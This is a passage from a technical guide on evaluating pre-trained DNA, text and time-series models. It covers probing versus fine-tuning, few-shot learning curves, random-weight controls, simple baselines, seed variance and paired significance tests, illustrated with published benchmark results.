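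Evaluators can also choose settings without a separate validation set for each dataset. *Project and Mix* (2026) follows earlier work in choosing all settings on ImageNet and keeping them fixed for every other dataset, though it reports that the results of existing methods then vary between datasets. Holding out one example at a time can also work when there is only one setting to choose. Li and colleagues used it to set the blending ratio and scored within 0.9 points of the result from the best ratio for the test set. If a rival method needs a validation set, the evaluator can follow *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025), which tunes such rivals on the test set and labels their scores as upper bounds. This favours the rivals, so a lead over them is more convincing.

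### Forty DNA models with one, ten and all labels

*GENEB* is the largest few-shot comparison of DNA models, covering 40 models and 100 classification tasks in 13 categories. It averages each frozen model's token vectors, trains a logistic regression on these averages and repeats this with five random seeds. It then averages the MCC within each category before averaging across categories, so that the 30 tasks on histones (the proteins that package DNA) do not dominate.

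The mean MCC fell from 0.488 with full training sets to 0.253 at 10-shot and 0.106 at 1-shot. Promoter tasks kept 39% of their full-data score at 1-shot, probably because promoters differ from other DNA in overall composition, which even one example can partly reveal, while DNA methylation, viral sequence and plant RNA tasks fell to within 0.03 of chance.

In 8 of the 13 categories, the best model with full data was not the best at 10-shot. On splice sites, where a cell cuts and rejoins a gene's transcript, the 2.5-billion-parameter Nucleotide Transformer (NT-2.5B-MS) led with full data, scoring 0.652 against 0.636 for LucaOne, a model trained on both nucleic acids and proteins. At 10-shot, LucaOne led with 0.298 against 0.242. On enhancers, which raise the activity of genes, Enformer fell from first with full data (0.539) to 34th at 10-shot (0.252), but on a separate set of mouse enhancers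 it came second in both settings.

Counting how often the top model changes exaggerates the instability a little, because even a tiny gap between two models can change which one leads. The correlation between the full-data and 10-shot rankings is more informative, and it was 0.91 for species classification, 0.77 for splice sites and 0.50 for methylation. Some of the reordering must also be noise, because the scores are so low and there were only five seeds. *GENEB* describes one of the changes as fragile.

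When nearly every model falls close to chance with few labels, the size of a model's drop mostly reflects how high it started, so a small drop is poor evidence of robustness. In *GENEB*, Evo-1, which learned from the DNA of bacteria and similar organisms, had the smallest drop from full data to 1-shot (0.196). GENERator-3B, which learned from the genes of plants, animals and other eukaryotes, had the largest (0.489). But Evo-1 had the lowest full-data score of all 40 models (0.298), and GENERator-3B had the highest (0.605). At 1-shot, GENERator-3B was still slightly ahead, with 0.116 to Evo-1's 0.102. Using percentages doesn't remove the problem, since Evo-1 also had the smallest relative drop at 10-shot (35%). Evaluators should report the few-shot scores themselves.

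*GENEB* also varied the strength of the penalty 10,000-fold, for 11 models on 13 tasks, to check whether it affected the model rankings.

| Labels | Mean correlation between rankings | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1-shot | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| 10-shot | 0.805 | 0.582 |
| Full data | 0.766 | 0.436 |

In a two-class task with one example per class, the penalty can't move the boundary, so the rankings in the first row would agree even if the embeddings were useless. *GENEB* therefore reads too much into this agreement in treating it as a sign that 1-shot rankings reflect the quality of the embeddings. The 10-shot row is a better test. Neighbouring penalties gave similar rankings there (correlations of at least 0.9), but extreme ones did not.

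LucaOne was the model most sensitive to the penalty, with an average full-data score on these tasks that ranged from 0.415 to 0.614. At *GENEB*'s standard setting it came third of the 11 models, with 0.573, but with the best penalty for each model it would have come first, ahead of GENERator-3B at 0.603. LucaOne trailed on splice sites by only 0.016 with full data, so a different penalty might have put it first there too. The change of leader may therefore be due as much to the penalty as to the number of labels.

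### Plotting the score against the number of labels

All 40 models in *GENEB* are pre-trained, so the benchmark can rank them but can't show whether any of them needs fewer labels than a model trained on simple features. It also uses only three label counts, too few to show where one model overtakes another. On splice sites, for example, the Nucleotide Transformer overtakes LucaOne somewhere between ten examples per class and the full training set.

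A learning curve, like the one Whitney and colleagues plotted for digit images, fills this gap. The evaluator puts the number of labels on a logarithmic axis and draws the baseline on the same plot. The table gives made-up accuracies for logistic regressions trained on a DNA embedding and on counts of six-letter strings.

| Labels per class | Embedding | String counts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
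| 1 | 0.56 | 0.53 | +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.57 | +0.07 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.64 | +0.08 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.72 | +0.05 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 | +0.01 |
| 300 | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.03 |

The plot shows the embedding's gain in accuracy as a vertical gap, which is largest at ten labels per class, and the labels it saves as a horizontal gap. The embedding reaches an accuracy of 0.72 with 10 labels per class, while the counts need 30, so it saves two thirds of the labelling. To reach 0.79, the embedding needs about 67 labels per class and the counts need 100, a saving of only a third. The embedding does not reach 0.84 within this range, so the counts are the better choice for a user who needs that accuracy.

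The curves cross at about 130 labels per class, so a user who will never have more than 50 should choose the embedding, and one who expects to collect 300 should choose the counts. But if the 95% interval for each difference is ±0.02, the evaluator can only place the crossing somewhere between 30 and 300, because the embedding is clearly ahead at 30 and clearly behind at 300, but either could be ahead at 100.

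If the curves meet but don't cross, the model saves labels without improving the final result. If the baseline is as good from the start, the model doesn't save any.

Adding examples to a prompt can also lower a model's score. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports F1 scores for two Llama models on 200 test items. With no examples, the 95% interval was 0.46–0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.86–0.95 for the 70-billion-parameter model. With two examples, the smaller model rose to 0.82–0.91 and the larger fell to 0.57–0.69. With five, the larger model recovered only to 0.73–0.84. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on whether they are tested with zero or two examples. However, the intervals reflect only the limited number of test items, not the choice of examples, and a different pair might have changed either model's score.

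## Fine-tuning the model on the task

Fine-tuning usually gives higher scores than probing, but those scores depend on several choices that probing does not involve. The evaluator is also no longer testing the pre-trained embeddings.

### Which weights to train, and how

The first choice is how much of the model to train. Training only the head is probing. Unfreezing the last few layers lets them recombine what the earlier layers pass on, but it can't recover anything the earlier layers have discarded. LoRA can reach every layer, but it restricts the form of each change. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction, and with few labels it is the most likely to overfit. The LoRA settings matter too: Patel and colleagues used a rank of 8 on all linear and convolutional layers, and a lower rank or fewer layers would have given the models less room to adapt. (LoRA also puts a random-weight control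 at a disadvantage, because most of its weights stay random.)

The number of weights is a poor predictor of how much memory fine-tuning needs. Patel and colleagues needed 40.8 GB to train all the weights of the 7.7-million-parameter Caduceus on a batch of 64 sequences, but only 14.7 GB for the 1.6-billion-parameter Mistral-DNA.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The new head starts with random weights, so the early corrections to the rest of the model are mostly noise, and a high rate can destroy useful features before the head has learned anything. A very low rate barely changes the model, and the score may be little better than a probe's. Luo and colleagues' one-shot tests showed that the best rate can vary a lot even between tasks drawn from one dataset. A fair comparison, including the train-before-test procedure for language models, therefore gives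 every model the same number of tuning trials rather than the same rate. Three to five rates, each about three times the last, are a reasonable start. The evaluator picks the rate with the best validation score, extending the range if that rate is at the edge.

Patel and colleagues list a single LoRA learning rate, 0.0001, for six DNA models that differ in architecture and range from 6.6 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Mistral-DNA, the largest, came last in nearly every fine-tuned test. It may be a weak model, since it also did poorly in many probing tests, but a search over learning rates would have made it clearer whether the chosen rate contributed.

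The evaluator also has to decide when to stop training. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two text encoders for up to 20 passes through the data. After each pass they measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, on a validation set. They stopped after five passes without improvement and kept the best version. Patel and colleagues instead kept the version with the lowest validation loss. These two rules can lead to different versions, because the loss often starts to worsen before the accuracy does, as Ethayarajh and colleagues found on SNLI.

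A small validation set makes the choice of version unreliable. One of the emotion datasets, German posts from Facebook, has 441 validation texts, and only about one of them expresses fear. Macro-F1 averages over the four emotions, so that one text can move it by up to 25 points. A low limit on the number of passes penalises models that learn slowly but would eventually do well.

The random seed determines the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Piccolo and colleagues used three seeds, and the best and worst scores differed by an average of 1.8 points for one encoder and 2.1 for the other, which corresponds to a standard deviation of a little over 1 point. With three seeds per model, the 95% interval for the difference between two such models is about ±2.5 points, and with ten seeds it is about ±1. Reporting only the best of ten seeds would inflate a score by about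 1.5 standard deviations.

### What fine-tuning does to the embeddings

Fine-tuning can raise a score by amplifying a weak signal that the embeddings already contain. In the four-group example, k-means split the points by laboratory because the label's coordinate was only a tenth as large as the laboratory's. If fine-tuning stretched the label's coordinate more than tenfold, k-means would split the points by label, and the adjusted Rand index would rise from about 0 to 1. The embeddings would contain no new information about the label, since a linear probe could already predict it for every point.

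The model can also learn new features from the labels. A fine-tuned score can't distinguish this from amplification, but a probe on the original embeddings can help. If the probe does well, amplification may be enough to explain the gain. If the probe is close to chance and a network trained from scratch does well, the model probably learned most of the task during fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also damage useful features. Suppose a model computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by v. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pre-training has found b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the model needs only a head with v = 2. But x₂ is 0 in all the fine-tuning examples.

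A probe trains v alone and reaches v = 2, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning starts with v near 0 and changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. It never changes b₂, because b₂ has no effect on any training example. If the steps are very small, v² − b₁² stays at its initial value of −1, so training ends with v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The model then computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. This is still correct on data like the training data, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it gives 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping early would not help, because v rises from near 0 to only 1.25.

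*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general version of this result for two-layer linear networks and tested it on image models. On average over ten datasets, fine-tuning was 85% accurate on new images from the same source as the training data, and a linear probe was 83% accurate. On images from a different source, fine-tuning was 59% accurate and the probe was 66% accurate.

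As a remedy, they also tested training the head first and then all the weights. In the example above, the head would reach v = 2 before fine-tuning began, so there would be no error left to correct and b₁ would not change. On the image datasets, this method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on the familiar source and 10 points on the unfamiliar one. The problem arises only if the pre-trained features are good and the new data are very different from the training data. Fine-tuning did better than the probe on unfamiliar data when Kumar and colleagues used an older model with weaker features, or when the new images closely resembled the training images.

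The emotion study has a similar result for text. XLM-EMO, an encoder already trained to recognise emotions, had an average macro-F1 of 0.616 on eight datasets as released. When Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned it on one dataset and tested it on the others, the average fell to 0.596, with a 95% interval for the loss of 0.9 to 3.1 points. This fits the theory, but the loss need not come from damaged embeddings, because fine-tuning also replaced XLM-EMO's trained head with a new one and the datasets follow different labelling guidelines. Training only a new head on the same datasets would have helped to separate these causes.

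### Six DNA models in every regime

In *DART-Eval*, Patel and colleagues tested the same six DNA models zero-shot, with a probe on frozen outputs and with LoRA, and compared them with networks trained from scratch. All the supervised tests used the same held-out chromosomes. The tasks concern regulatory DNA, and several involve accessibility, which is how open a stretch of DNA is to the proteins that bind it. The table gives the range across the six models.

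| Task and score | Zero-shot | Probe | LoRA | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring real regulatory elements to shuffled copies, accuracy | 0.745–0.971 | 0.859–0.959 | 0.905–0.976 | 0.932 |
| Preferring protein-binding motifs to shuffled ones, median accuracy | 0.565–0.645 by likelihood, 0.495–0.510 by embedding distance | – | – | – |
| Naming the cell line in which an element is active, accuracy | Poor clusters | 0.281–0.587 | 0.402–0.671 | 0.474 (small network), 0.667 (large) |
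| Predicting accessibility in one cell line, Spearman correlation | – | 0.251–0.490 | 0.372–0.515 | 0.540 |
| Finding variants that change accessibility, six African populations, AUROC | 0.480–0.525 | 0.502–0.566 | 0.510–0.650 | 0.772 |
| The same, Yoruba people only, AUROC | 0.436–0.613 | 0.432–0.516 | 0.499–0.697 | 0.892 |

The motif test covered 1,443 short patterns that proteins bind to, each inserted into 100 neutral sequences. The models assigned higher probabilities to the real motifs slightly more than half the time, but the distances between embeddings distinguished the real motifs no better than chance.

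The zero-shot test for the cell lines clustered the embeddings with k-means. Only a simple baseline, a list of the known motifs in each sequence, gave useful clusters. With labels, the ranking of the models changed almost completely between the probe and LoRA. HyenaDNA was first with a probe (0.587) but fifth with LoRA (0.610), while Caduceus rose from last (0.281) to first (0.671). The Caduceus probe was not far above chance for five cell lines, and a large network trained from scratch nearly matched Caduceus with LoRA, scoring 0.667. Caduceus therefore probably learned most of this task from the labels, although its probe could use only the last layer and may have missed information in earlier ones.

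A fine-tuned model can nearly match a supervised baseline on held-out DNA and still do much worse at scoring genetic variants. Patel and colleagues compared the fine-tuned Nucleotide Transformer with a supervised baseline, ChromBPNet, a fairly small convolutional network designed for accessibility data. For separating accessible DNA from background in one cell line, the Nucleotide Transformer had an AUROC of 0.938 and ChromBPNet had 0.940. The researchers then used the same trained models to score variants by predicting accessibility for both versions of a sequence and taking the difference. The Nucleotide Transformer scored 0.623 and 0.697 on the two variant datasets, and ChromBPNet scored 0.772 and 0.892.

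Some of ChromBPNet's lead may come from its training rather than its architecture. It learned to predict both the total accessibility signal and its shape at each base, while the fine-tuned DNA models seem to have learned only the total. According to *ChromBPNet*, the model also learns the biases of the enzymes used in the experiments and separates them from the effects of the DNA sequence. The comparison can still help someone choose a tool, but these differences make it weaker evidence about pre-training. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics*, a July 2026 review, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues conclude that models of this kind do well on held-out regions but still generalise inconsistently across genetic variants and cell types.

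LoRA beat the probe for all six models on both variant datasets, even though the models had seen no variants in training. This is consistent with the result of Kumar and colleagues, which holds only when the frozen features are good. Here the probes scored close to chance, so fine-tuning had few good features to damage.

Later work suggests that the choice of pre-training data and objective was part of the problem. *Short-Context Regulatory DNA Language Models with Motif-Discovery Regularization* (Patel and Kundaje, 2026) introduces ARSENAL, a model trained on short stretches of DNA rich in regulatory elements, with an added objective that encourages it to discover motifs. Without labels, it recovered motifs and scored regulatory variants better than other DNA models. Adding its embeddings to a supervised model also helped on the tasks where the 2024 models had trailed. The combined model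 predicted accessibility better than strong baselines trained from scratch, in several cell types, and it improved variant scoring.

Further training of a general DNA model can help too. *JEPA-DNA* reports that, in tests with several seeds, its added objective improved the third version of the Nucleotide Transformer on eight of nine tasks, and the drop on the ninth was well within the variation between seeds. DNABERT-2 and HyenaDNA each improved on six tasks and got worse on three.

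Newer general models still have gaps. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) tests, without labels, five DNA models, including the 1-billion-parameter Evo 2. Some regulatory elements can compensate for a damaged one, but only in the right position. The models scored 0.40 to 0.52 at telling properly placed elements from scrambled ones, where 0.5 is chance. They seem to have responded mainly to the proportion of A and T in the sequence.

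### Fine-tuned encoders against zero-shot systems

For text, a user may be able to skip fine-tuning. Piccolo and colleagues compared five zero-shot systems with fine-tuned encoders at deciding whether a text expresses joy, sadness, anger or fear, using ten social-media datasets in five languages. The three leading zero-shot systems were GPT-6 Luna, Jev and OpenAI Decisions. GPT-6 Luna is a general language model, while the other two are "decision models", which take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each answer. The three systems had average macro-F1 scores of 0.706 to 0.708, compared with 0.717 for an encoder called tabularisai after fine-tuning on each dataset.

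The small average gap hides large differences between datasets.

| Dataset | Training texts | Jev, zero-shot | tabularisai, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHTER, German | 1,388 | 0.845 | 0.712 |
| SemEval-2018, English | 4,257 | 0.798 | 0.797 |
| GoEmotions, English | 24,802 | 0.598 | 0.778 |
| Average of all ten | | 0.708 | 0.717 |

If every dataset counts equally, Jev is 0.9 points behind the fine-tuned encoders, which is not a significant difference (95% interval from 4.5 points behind to 1.0 ahead). Jev would be about 1 point ahead without GoEmotions and 2.4 points behind without BRIGHTER. Weighting the datasets by their number of test texts gives these two nearly half the total weight. The fine-tuned encoders then lead the three systems by a significant 1.3 to 2.2 points. The gap is between 0 and 2.6 points under nearly all the weightings that Piccolo and colleagues tried.

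Datasets can reasonably be weighted equally or by number of texts, depending on whether the reader wants performance on a typical dataset from this collection or on a typical text. For a user with a new dataset, the variation between datasets matters more than the average. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that Jev could be anywhere from 22 points behind to 20 ahead on such a dataset. Fine-tuning tended to do better on datasets with more training texts, but much of this pattern comes from GoEmotions.

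The comparison could also be biased in either direction. The encoders are fairly small and were all trained at one learning rate, so a larger or better-tuned encoder might have done better. Nobody outside the companies knows what data the leading zero-shot systems were trained on, and it may include some of these public datasets.

### Fine-tuning can change which input works best

Keeping the best zero-shot input format for fine-tuning is risky, as *IdioLink* (Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) shows. The benchmark tests whether an embedding model can retrieve texts that share the meaning of an idiom such as "break the ice", including texts that express it in other words. The main score is R-precision. If 60 texts are relevant, R-precision is the percentage of the top 60 results that are relevant.

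Two changes to the query raised average R-precision across 24 zero-shot models. Adding an instruction that names the idiom and asks for texts with the same meaning raised it by 11.2 points. Averaging only the vectors of the idiom's tokens, instead of embedding the whole sentence, raised it by 12.1 points. Both changes together raised it by 22.0 points.

They then fine-tuned five models on 440 queries about 22 idioms and tested them on 75 other idioms. The table shows two of these models, each trained and tested in the same format.

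| Query | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, zero-shot | The same, fine-tuned | E5-base, zero-shot | The same, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 15.7 | 46.0 | 20.0 | 55.4 |
| Whole sentence with instruction | 25.9 | 42.1 | 24.3 | 54.7 |
| Idiom's tokens | 28.4 | 49.7 | 30.2 | 55.6 |
| Idiom's tokens with instruction | 31.7 | 49.2 | 35.4 | 51.4 |

For E5, the best zero-shot format became the worst after fine-tuning. Without training, the instruction is one of the few signs of which phrase matters. Training examples can also teach this, so the instruction may become redundant or even distracting. Qwen3 and E5 achieved their best results, 51.3 and 58.6, when trained on whole sentences without instructions, with the idiom's tokens used only in testing.

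SBERT, another of the five models, scored 42.0 when trained on the idiom's tokens alone and 48.0 when trained with the instruction as well. Golan Hashiloni and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they conclude that instructions in training consistently harm performance. It is safer to repeat the comparison of formats after fine-tuning, using validation data. It is also worth including a simple baseline such as BM25, a standard method that searches by matching words. Given only the idiom, BM25 scored 49.2, about the same as the fine-tuned Qwen3 with the idiom's tokens.

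### Signs of trouble

A large spread across seeds is the easiest warning to spot. On *IdioLink*'s other score, which rewards relevant texts near the top of the results, the fine-tuned model Drama averaged 80.2 with a standard deviation of 3.5 over three seeds. It averaged 81.6 when trained with instructions, but a difference of 1.4 means little with that much noise. SBERT's standard deviation without instructions was only 0.3, so an evaluator can't assume that the noise measured on one model applies to others. A large spread often means that the learning rate is too high or that there are too few labels.

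A paper may also report error bars that do not measure variation between seeds. In *DART-Eval*, the accuracies for cell lines have error bars of about ±0.002, roughly what the number of test sequences alone would produce. They do not show whether Caduceus would keep its 0.004 lead over the network trained from scratch if both were retrained.

Another warning sign is that every method scores close to the maximum. Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026), in *DNA Language Models*, fine-tuned DNABERT-2 and two convolutional networks, U-Net and ConvNova, on 28 DNA datasets. On one set of promoters, their MCCs were 0.94, 0.92 and 0.92, respectively. On five datasets of protein binding sites in human DNA, their average MCCs were 0.70, 0.42 and 0.44. Testing only on the promoters would have missed DNABERT-2's large advantage on the binding datasets. The easiest task in *DART-Eval* has the same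 problem, since four of the six models scored between 0.971 and 0.976 with LoRA.

The most serious sign is a gain that disappears on data from a new source. As released, tabularisai had a macro-F1 of 0.525 on the ten emotion datasets. Fine-tuning it on each dataset's own training texts raised this to 0.717, but fine-tuning it on a different dataset raised it only to 0.553. Most of the 19-point gain therefore depended on having labels from the same dataset. The best substitute was often the same collection in another language, which suggests that the encoder had learned much about how each collection was put together and labelled. An evaluator who wants to claim that the gain extends to other sources should keep at least one dataset from a different laboratory or platform out of both training and tuning, and report both the probe's and the fine-tuned model's scores on it.

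## Building baselines that show what pre-training added

A model can score well after probing or fine-tuning for reasons other than pre-training, and different baselines test for different reasons.

| Baseline | How to build it | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features | Train the same classifier on the one-hot sequence or on counts of short strings | The raw input already makes the task easy |
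| Supervised model from scratch | Train a network designed for the task and tune its settings properly | The labels are enough without any pre-training |
| Random-weight control | Replace the model's weights with random ones and repeat the evaluation | The architecture, tokenizer and pooling produce the score |
| Pre-training on the task's own data | Pre-train on the task's training sequences without their labels, then fine-tune | Pre-training helps, but the large general dataset does not |

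String counts ignore where each string occurs, so they suit tasks that depend on overall composition. One-hot input is better suited to tasks such as splice-site prediction, where a few positions matter. An evaluator who is unsure can run both and keep the one that does better on validation data.

The baseline should also count strings as long as the model's tokens. *From k-mers to Genomic Foundation Models* classifies sequences of COX1, a gene that biologists use to identify species, using either DNA models' embeddings or counts of strings of up to six letters. The length of the patterns that the tokenizer captured mattered most for fine distinctions such as species. Comparing a model that reads six-letter tokens with counts of three-letter strings would therefore give the model an advantage unrelated to pre-training. The pre-training data also mattered, since models trained on eukaryotes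 transferred differently from models trained on prokaryotes (mainly bacteria), even with the same tokenizer.

Under full fine-tuning, a random-weight control is a network trained from scratch with the pre-trained model's architecture. That architecture may be a poor choice without pre-trained weights. A supervised baseline can instead use whatever architecture works best.

### Splitting the gain

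Let S be the score with simple features, R the score of the random-weight control and P the score of the pre-trained model. The gain over simple features then has two parts:

P − S = (R − S) + (P − R)

R − S is the contribution of the architecture, including its tokenizer and pooling, and P − R is the contribution of pre-training. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | S | R | P | P − S | R − S | P − R |
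|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.68 | −0.02 | −0.15 | +0.13 |

Models A and B improve on simple features by the same amount, but nearly all of A's gain comes from its architecture. Without pre-training, B scores 0.15 below the simple features, so pre-training added 0.15 more than B's overall gain shows. Pre-training also helped C a lot, but a user would still be better off with the simple features.

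*BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case that resembles C. It tested how well models predict the effects of 590,104 mutations on RNA splicing in 466 genes. Linear regression models were trained on frozen embeddings and scored by their average correlation with the measurements within each held-out gene. String counts scored 0.318, a random-weight copy of the 650-million-parameter NTv3 scored 0.144, and the pre-trained NTv3 scored 0.187. The total difference of −0.131 between the pre-trained NTv3 and string counts is therefore the sum of −0.174 from the architecture and +0.043 from pre-training.

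Further training on measurements of DNA function raised NTv3's score to 0.564, above the 0.488 of a network trained from scratch on the task. This gain came from labelled data, so it is weak evidence for what pre-training on unlabelled sequences adds. Pre-training's small contribution may not be typical, because a 100-million-parameter NTv3 scored 0.349 before the extra training.

If the evaluator chose the layer and pooling that suit the pre-trained model, the randomly initialized control may score badly only because a different layer would have suited it better. The evaluator should therefore run the same search separately for the control. Drawing the random weights several times and averaging the scores also helps. Each draw should use the developers' own initialization method from before pre-training, since a network with badly scaled weights can lose information that a normal untrained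 one would keep.

### Why an untrained network can score well

In the earlier example with two numbers, x₁ and x₂, a linear classifier on the raw input could not determine whether their signs agreed. We can add one unit of an untrained network, which computes max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂), where 1 and 0.5 stand for random weights.

| x₁, x₂ | Unit's output | Output − 0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
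| −1, −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last column, a linear combination of the unit's output and the raw input, separates the two classes perfectly. Any other non-zero weights would also work. The untrained unit has made the label available to a linear classifier, so beating simple features doesn't prove that a model learned anything in pre-training.

*Inflammation-linked aging signals in frozen single-cell foundation models* uses probes to predict a cell donor's age from four classes, so chance accuracy is 0.25. Probes on Geneformer's embeddings reached 0.344 with pre-trained weights and 0.236 with random ones, which suggests that pre-training supplied the signal. Probes on scGPT's layer 9 reached 0.276 with pre-trained weights and 0.278 with random ones. Without the random-weight baseline, someone could have credited scGPT's pre-training with a weak age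 signal.

### Seven DNA models and their untrained copies

*Tokenization to Transfer*, which Vishniakov, Viswanathan and colleagues first posted in 2024 as *Genomic Foundationless Models*, compares seven DNA models with random-weight controls on 52 tasks. The comparison used nearly 10,000 fine-tuning runs, including a search over learning rates and other settings for each model and task. The table gives the average gain from pre-training on a set of histone tasks.

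| Model | Tokens | Gain in MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Caduceus | Single bases | +0.014 |
| HyenaDNA | Single bases | +0.031 |
| Mistral | Single bases | +0.148 |
| DNABERT-2 | Byte-pair | +0.059 |
| GENA-LM | Byte-pair | +0.121 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, 500 million parameters | Fixed-length strings | +0.111 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2, 50 million parameters | Fixed-length strings | +0.177 |

The 8-million-parameter control for Caduceus had an average MCC of about 0.62 on difficult histone and enhancer tasks, higher than the pre-trained GENA-LM and the 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer.

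Vishniakov and colleagues attribute the differences in gain mainly to the tokenizer. A model that reads single bases has only four symbols to learn, so an untrained copy can learn to use them during fine-tuning. With thousands of tokens, an untrained copy starts with no information that ATTGCA and ATTGCC are nearly the same string. Pre-training gives a model many more examples to learn this from.

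Mistral doesn't fit this pattern, since it uses single-base tokens and still gained 0.148. Architecture could also explain the differences, because the two models with the smallest gains, Caduceus and HyenaDNA, are the only two that aren't transformers. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the architecture.

In a more controlled experiment, Vishniakov and colleagues changed only the tokenizer, training two HyenaDNA models of the same size on the same data for the same number of steps. The version that read single bases had the lower pre-training loss (1.180 against 1.215), but the version that read six-letter strings had a much higher average MCC on the tasks (0.326 against 0.139). The tokenizer matters, and a low pre-training loss is a poor guide to task performance. But these scores alone don't show that pre-training helps more with six-letter strings,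 because that would require a random-weight control for each version.

The effect of the tokenizer also varies between architectures. When Karpinsky and colleagues switched two convolutional networks from single bases to byte-pair tokens, the average MCC over 28 datasets fell from 0.578 to 0.345 for U-Net and from 0.611 to 0.497 for ConvNova.

*Tokenization to Transfer* also reports that full fine-tuning consistently beat LoRA, and that LoRA makes random-weight controls look worse than they are. LoRA leaves most of a control's weights random, so the gap between the pre-trained model and the control partly reflects how hard it is to get a random network to perform well by training only a few weights. An evaluator who uses LoRA for the pre-trained model should train the control once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, and report both scores.

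Another test used XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to sort sequences into nine biotypes (classes of genes and their products) from frozen embeddings. With 64-coordinate embeddings, pre-trained models did better than random ones. With larger embeddings, five of the seven random models beat their pre-trained counterparts, probably because the classifier had more random combinations of the input to choose from. If the control has more coordinates than the pre-trained model, the two are no longer matched, and the result shows only that a wider embedding can replace pre-training on this task, not that pre-training added nothing.

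The variant tests are also hard to interpret. For some models, the original and mutated embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.99 even after half the bases had changed, but a few dominant coordinates could account for this. On disease variants from ClinVar, the likelihood ratios had AUROCs from 0.345 to 0.536. Vishniakov and colleagues treat this range as close to chance. But 0.345 is well below 0.5, which suggests that at least one model distinguished harmful from harmless variants to some degree but ranked them in the wrong direction.

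The 2024 version concluded that most current DNA models "provide minimal utility, even for basic tasks". The published version instead describes modest improvements that depend on the tokenizer, which is a better description of gains of up to 0.177.

### A paired comparison on time series

In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) ran a similar comparison on datasets where each example consists of several series recorded together. They froze seven pre-trained models from four families and trained four kinds of classifier on their embeddings, then did the same with five random-weight copies of each model. Averaging over classifiers and copies gave each model a pre-trained score and a random-weight score on each of 26 or 27 datasets, for 183 pairs in all. The pre-trained score was higher in 127 pairs, equal in 3 and lower in 53,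 and the mean gain from pre-training was 2.58 percentage points.

A gain this small would be hard to see by comparing the two sets of scores as a whole, because the datasets differ so much in difficulty. The random copies of one model, MOMENT-Small, had an accuracy of 98% on one dataset and 12% on another. A paired test removes this variation by using only the difference between the two scores on each dataset.

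Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the losses. Suppose five datasets have differences of +5, +4, +3, +2 and −1 points. The only loss is the smallest difference, so the sum is 1. If pre-training had no effect, each sign would be as likely to be plus as minus, and the sum would be 1 or less in only 2 of the 32 possible patterns of signs. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to 4 of 32, a p-value of 0.125. Four wins out of five are therefore weak evidence, even though the only loss is small.

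Testing seven models also raises the chance of a false positive. If pre-training helped none of them and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by seven, the next smallest by six, and so on. If a corrected value is smaller than the one before it, the correction raises it to match.

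| Model | Mean gain in points (95% interval) | Wins and losses | p-value | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuTime | 5.19 (2.80 to 7.85) | 21, 5 | Below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| MOMENT-Small | 2.29 (−1.20 to 5.46) | 21, 4 | 0.011 | 0.066 |
| UniTS | 2.24 (0.80 to 3.83) | 18, 8 | 0.021 | 0.107 |
| Mantis | 2.56 (−0.29 to 5.45) | 18, 7 | 0.053 | 0.210 |
| MOMENT-Large | 1.76 (−1.73 to 4.82) | 16, 10 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
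| MantisV2 | 2.58 (0.16 to 5.08) | 16, 10 | 0.116 | 0.233 |
| MOMENT-Base | 1.43 (−2.02 to 4.67) | 17, 9 | 0.143 | 0.233 |

Three models have p-values below 0.05 before the correction, but only NuTime does afterwards. Pre-training may still have helped the other six. MOMENT-Base's interval, for example, includes gains of more than 4 points. A test on all 183 pairs together gave a p-value below 0.001, but it treats the pairs as independent even though the same datasets recur for every model. All seven mean gains are positive, so pre-training probably helps a little on average.

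The effect of pre-training varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Pre-training lowered MOMENT-Small's accuracy from 48.8% to 27.0% on one dataset of hand movements and raised it from 52.5% to 74.0% on EigenWorms. The effect also depended on the classifier. MOMENT-Large gained 2.6 points with linear classifiers and 0.9 with nonlinear ones, while Mantis gained 1.2 and 4.0. An evaluator who used only linear classifiers would have concluded that pre-training helped MOMENT-Large more than it helped Mantis.

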